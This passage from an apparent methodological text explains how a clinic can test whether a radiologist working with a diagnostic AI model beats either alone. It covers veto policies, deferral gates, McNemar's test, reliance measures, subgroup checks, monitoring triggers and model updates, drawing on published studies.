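Model failure is a stronger argument for a veto, but its strength depends on how often the model fails and whether anyone notices. Suppose that on some days the model estimates a 30% risk for each of 100 patients whose true risk is 90%, and the temporary radiologist correctly says 90%. On such a day, free overrides would produce no error, compared with 360,000 under a ban and 72,000 if the check of reasons still accepted four in five good overrides. If all the remaining days were like the original example, free overrides would beat a ban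 once the model failed on more than about 16% of days, but would beat the check only if the model failed on more than half. People may also miss a failure, as most of the physicians did when the heart-sound AI deteriorated, so the clinic has to monitor the model's accuracy whether or not it allows a veto.

The clinic could let the radiologist veto any decision for any reason without letting her substitute her own answer. It would then send the case to a colleague or for another test. In an emergency, she could treat the patient at once and explain afterwards. This would require extra readings and cause some delay, especially with someone as easily alarmed as the temporary radiologist, but nobody would have to carry out a decision they believed was dangerous. A sudden rise in vetoes would also be a sign that the model might be failing.

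## Checking that the system beats both the person and the model

A sudden rise in vetoes may be a sign that the clinic's model is failing, but to find out whether the whole system is worth having, the clinic has to compare it with the radiologist or the model working alone, whichever is more accurate. The radiologist gets 855 of the 1,000 X-rays right and the model gets 865, so a system that got 860 right would improve on her but still make five more mistakes than the model alone.

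For every case, the comparison requires a log of the radiologist's unaided judgement, the model's answer, the system's final answer and the outcome.

### Most tested combinations fall short

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

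The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19. That gain could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Combinations gained 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

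In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the average is weak evidence about gates.

The same pattern appears with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but that analysis was exploratory, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Both meta-analyses also slightly underrate combinations relative to the better partner, because the higher of two noisy scores tends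 to overstate that partner's true performance.

### When a system beats both partners

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly what a system must do to succeed. Suppose that whenever the person and the model agree, the system gives their shared answer, as a gate always does. The system can then differ from the model only where it follows the person instead, so

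system's correct answers − model's correct answers = model errors the person corrects − correct model answers the person replaces.

The same equation holds with the person and the model swapped. The system therefore beats both the person and the model if and only if each corrects more errors in the other's decisions than it introduces.

The clinic's gate meets both conditions. On the 200 deferred cases, the radiologist corrects 45 of the model's errors and makes 15 that the model would not have made, which gives the system a lead of 30 over the model alone. On the other 800, if her errors and the model's are independent within each group, the model is right and she would have been wrong on about 94 cases, while the reverse is true of about 54. The difference is the system's lead of 40 over the radiologist alone.

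Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In three of the sets, the final decisions beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In the other four, the AI did better than the clinicians alone, and clinicians who overruled it were wrong more often than right. In a study of knee scans, for example, they overruled the AI 238 times when it was correct and 202 times when it was incorrect.

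In the four failures, clinicians seem to have corrected the AI too freely. By the researchers' own counts, those who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 74% of the time, and they rejected a correct AI answer about eight times as often as they gave in to a wrong one. The researchers instead describe the failures as a dominance trap, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

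Combining human and AI answers does not guarantee a gain, even when people could correct many of the model's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. A vote of three raters was right where the AI model Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing the right source when the two differed would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 set-ups that chose between human and AI answers by confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

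### A paired test of the gain

All the evidence that the clinic's gate improves on the model comes from 60 X-rays, the deferred cases on which the radiologist and the model disagree. If deferral made no difference on average, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the split would usually be close to 30 and 30. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split of 45 and 15 departs from that:

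(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 15 or more about once in 9,000 times. The result is therefore strong evidence of a gain, estimated at 3 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.5. If the clinic had tested the system on one batch of 1,000 X-rays and the model on another, the interval around the same gain would have run from roughly 0 to 6 points, because one batch might have been easier.

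The system must also beat the radiologist. The same test on the other 800 cases gives (94 − 54)² / (94 + 54), or about 10.8, which is strong evidence too.

If the clinic used the same 1,000 X-rays to design the gate, these figures overstate how well it works, and the clinic should repeat the test on later patients. The result also applies only to this radiologist. To show that the gate works with radiologists in general, the clinic would need to test it with many of them.

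McNemar's test counts every error equally. Suppose instead that an unnecessary treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed illness as 5. The model should then recommend treating all 200 of these patients, for a total harm of 140, while acting on her flags gives a total of 90. The reduction of 50 has a 95% interval from about 7 to 93, so the evidence that she reduces harm is much weaker than the evidence that she improves accuracy. The clinic also has to adjust the model's recommendations to these weights before comparing. The model's original answers miss 60 ill patients, for a harm of 300, and comparing her flags with those answers would exaggerate the reduction to 210.

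### Why accuracy on deferred cases misleads

The radiologist is right on 85% of the cases the gate sends her, and the model would have been right on only 70% of them, so deferral improves accuracy. The model is right on 90.6% of the cases it keeps, but those cases are easier. Comparing that figure with the radiologist's 85% could mislead a manager into thinking that deferral lowers quality.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the gate sent her 200 routine cases instead, her score would rise to 90%, but the system would do worse because she would get 180 right where the model would have got 190.

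*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the effect of deferral as the person's accuracy minus the model's on the same deferred cases. Multiplying this effect by the share of cases deferred gives the overall gain. For the clinic, that is 15 points × 0.2 = 3 points.

When an organisation hasn't kept the model's answers on deferred cases, Palomba and colleagues suggest comparing cases just on either side of the gate's threshold, which should be alike except in who decided them. The estimate holds only near the threshold, so it can't show how much deferral helps on the cases furthest from it. Near the threshold, the person and the model should perform about equally if the gate is well set and the person's time costs nothing. Storing the model's answer for every case is cheaper and more informative.

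Missing outcomes are harder to replace. In a trial described in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody knows how many defendants given cash bail would have behaved well without it. But random assignment makes the total number of defendants who would behave well without cash bail about equal in the two halves of the trial, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

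Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, of whom N would behave well if released without bail. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 700, and 100 of them misbehave. The errors are those 100 plus the N − 600 defendants who would have behaved well but were not released without bail, for a total of N − 500. With the recommendation, the judge releases 720, and 100 misbehave, so the errors are N − 520. The recommendation prevents 20 errors, whatever N is.

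In the real trial, the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who didn't need it. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, but they compared the two at equal release rates, which removes any penalty for harshness. Whether the person or the model does better can therefore depend on the model's threshold, so the clinic should set a sensible threshold before deciding which of them the system has to beat.

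### Measures of appropriate reliance

When a person sees the model's answer before deciding, researchers often measure whether she relies on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies. Some of them reported, among other measures, how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but those figures alone don't show whether people were right to do so. Two better measures use the person's first answer:

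- relative AI reliance, the share of cases where she was wrong and the AI was right in which she switched
- relative self-reliance, the share of cases where she was right and the AI was wrong in which she kept her answer.

Neither measure covers cases where the radiologist and the model agreed from the start, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, agreement doesn't reveal whether she relied on the model. Both measures would therefore leave out the 15 ill patients whom the clinic's radiologist and its model both miss.

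High scores do not guarantee a good system, as the counts from four of Campagner and colleagues' clinical studies show.

| Study | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy minus better partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 16% | 91% | −3.0 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | 34% | 78% | +1.6 points |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 64% | +3.4 points |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 90% | +9.4 points |

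The clinicians reading knee scans resisted the AI's errors better than any other group, but theirs is the only system here that lost. A system can lose even when people score well on both measures. Suppose a person and a model disagree 100 times, and the model is right in 90 cases and the person in the other 10. If she switches in 60% of the 90 and holds firm in 90% of the 10, she ends up right 63 times, compared with 90 if she had always followed the model.

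The measures also score each decision by how it turned out. Following a model that is right nine times in ten is sensible, even on the occasion when it turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much accuracy a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much by following it in the wrong cases.

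A person and a model might disagree on 100 cases of two recognisable kinds, 50 of each, with the model right in 40 of the first kind and the person right in 40 of the second. The best policy is to follow the model on the first kind and the person on the second, which gets 80 right. Someone who also follows the model half the time, but at random, gets 50 right, and the whole loss comes from choosing the wrong cases. Someone who follows the model on all 50 of the first kind and 20 of the second gets 68 right, and that loss comes from following the model too often. Telling people to trust the model less would help only the second of these people. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, they found that nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong cases, although the original researchers had blamed excessive trust.

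The person's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong is an especially useful check. Shi and colleagues found that raters' overall accuracy hardly changed when they could see three possible answers from Sonnet (61.7%, against 62.5% without them), but on the questions Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers caution that they did not design this comparison to establish cause. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on questions where the AI had low confidence, which is where a gated system would most need human help. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

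### Checks by group

Accuracy can improve overall without improving for every group of patients. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral raised accuracy on male patients' deferred cases by up to 26 points, while the gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. Their significance threshold was very strict, and a real gain can fail to meet it, so their conclusion that deferral did not benefit women is too strong. The clinic should test the difference between the groups directly.

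Suppose half of its 200 deferred patients are women. The radiologist corrects 30 of the model's errors and adds 5 of her own among the men, but corrects 15 and adds 10 among the women. She therefore improves accuracy by 25 percentage points for men and 5 for women. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is probably real. She may have less practice with how the disease looks in women, or the model may already read women's X-rays better than men's.

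The clinic should also compare how often the gate defers cases from each group to a person. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, warn that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so a gate based on confidence sends more of their cases to a person working unaided. One loan applicant could then get a quick, consistent decision while another with similar finances waits longer for one that depends on which officer handles the file. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this may be unlawful under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everybody. They consider it legally safer to show the person every prediction, with a warning on uncertain ones, but they don't know whether that improves decisions. The clinic could record the radiologist's judgement before showing her the flagged prediction.

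Where people can override the model, the clinic should compare how often they do so for each group and how often those overrides are right. If 60% of overrides are right for one group and 30% for another, someone should read the reasons given for them. The clinic should also count missed illnesses and unnecessary treatments separately, because a group with few total errors may still have most of the missed illnesses.

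### A monitoring routine

Campagner and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy, how often the person and the model disagree, and how often each corrects the other. The disagreement rate is the quickest signal because it can be calculated before outcomes are known. If the radiologist usually disagrees with the model on 60 of 200 deferred cases and that number drops to 30, either the patients or her way of judging cases has changed.

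To make corrections, the clinic needs outcomes and her opinion on cases the gate would not normally send her. For every 1,000 X-rays, the clinic could pick 80 of the 800 that the model decides, mix them unmarked into her queue and test all 80 patients. The extra readings would also help the clinic check whether she has recovered from fatigue, but they would raise her workload from 200 readings to 280.

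The clinic can then set two triggers for an investigation:

- The model gets 28 or more of the last 200 sampled cases wrong. About 19 is normal. This would raise a false alarm at about 2% of checks and catch a doubling of the error rate about 96% of the time.
- The radiologist is right in 36 or fewer of her last 60 disagreements with the model on deferred cases, where 45 is normal. The false alarm rate is about 1%, and the check would notice about 95% of the time if she had become no better than a coin toss.

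Collecting 200 sampled cases takes 2,500 X-rays, so the first trigger is slow. The clinic can get a faster warning from seeded cases, which are old X-rays with known outcomes that it slips into the queue, including some the model got wrong. If the radiologist normally catches 16 of 20 such errors after seeing the model's answer and now catches 10, she may have stopped looking closely. Disease should be about as common in the seeded cases as in the real queue, or they will change what she expects to find.

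A trigger should lead to an investigation before any retraining. If a scanner is faulty, a gate retrained on its images will learn to compensate for the fault and will be wrong again once somebody repairs the scanner.

Every update to the model requires a new test, even if the new version is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make a team worse by introducing errors that its users have not learned to expect. A gate can go out of date in the same way. The table shows correct answers out of 1,000 under two possible updates, with the gate still deferring the 200 unusual cases.

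| Model | Routine | Unusual | Ambiguous | Model alone | With the old gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 665 | 140 | 60 | 865 | 895 |
| Update A | 665 | 176 | 60 | 901 | 895 |
| Update B | 650 | 160 | 60 | 870 | 880 |

Update A improves the model only on cases that the gate sends to the radiologist, so the system's accuracy stays at 89.5%. A chart of that accuracy would not reveal that the updated model alone would now get six more cases right, without the 200 readings by the radiologist. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* predicts that as an AI grows stronger, using it alone eventually becomes the best arrangement. Update B is better than the current model by itself but makes the system worse, because it improves on cases the radiologist already decides and does worse on the routine cases left to the model.

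The clinic can find both problems before installation by running the new model on stored X-rays that its makers did not use in training. The clinic needs new readings from the radiologist only if she will see the new model's answers.

### Signs of common failures

| Sign | Likely cause | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears on new patients | The gate learned chance patterns | How many groups and thresholds the designers tried, and on how many cases |
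| Radiologist and model both get worse on deferred cases | Harder cases or poorer images | Disease rates, referral patterns, scanner settings |
| Only the radiologist gets worse, and only on deferred cases | A lopsided queue | The mix of diseases in the queue, and her accuracy on sampled routine cases |
| She gets worse late in the session | Fatigue | Accuracy by time of day and number of cases read |
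| She agrees with the model more often, but accuracy does not rise | She is copying the model | Whether the software locks her first answer, and her results on seeded model errors |
| She often rejects the model's answer and is usually wrong | Overconfidence, or evidence counted twice | Her stated reasons, and how often she learns the outcomes |
| System accuracy is steady while the model alone improves | An outdated gate | The new model's answers on deferred cases |
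| The gain appears only among patients whom doctors chose to test | Missing outcomes | Results from randomly tested patients |
| One group gains little or has far more deferrals | Too little training data, or poor calibration for that group | Calibration, corrections and added errors by group |
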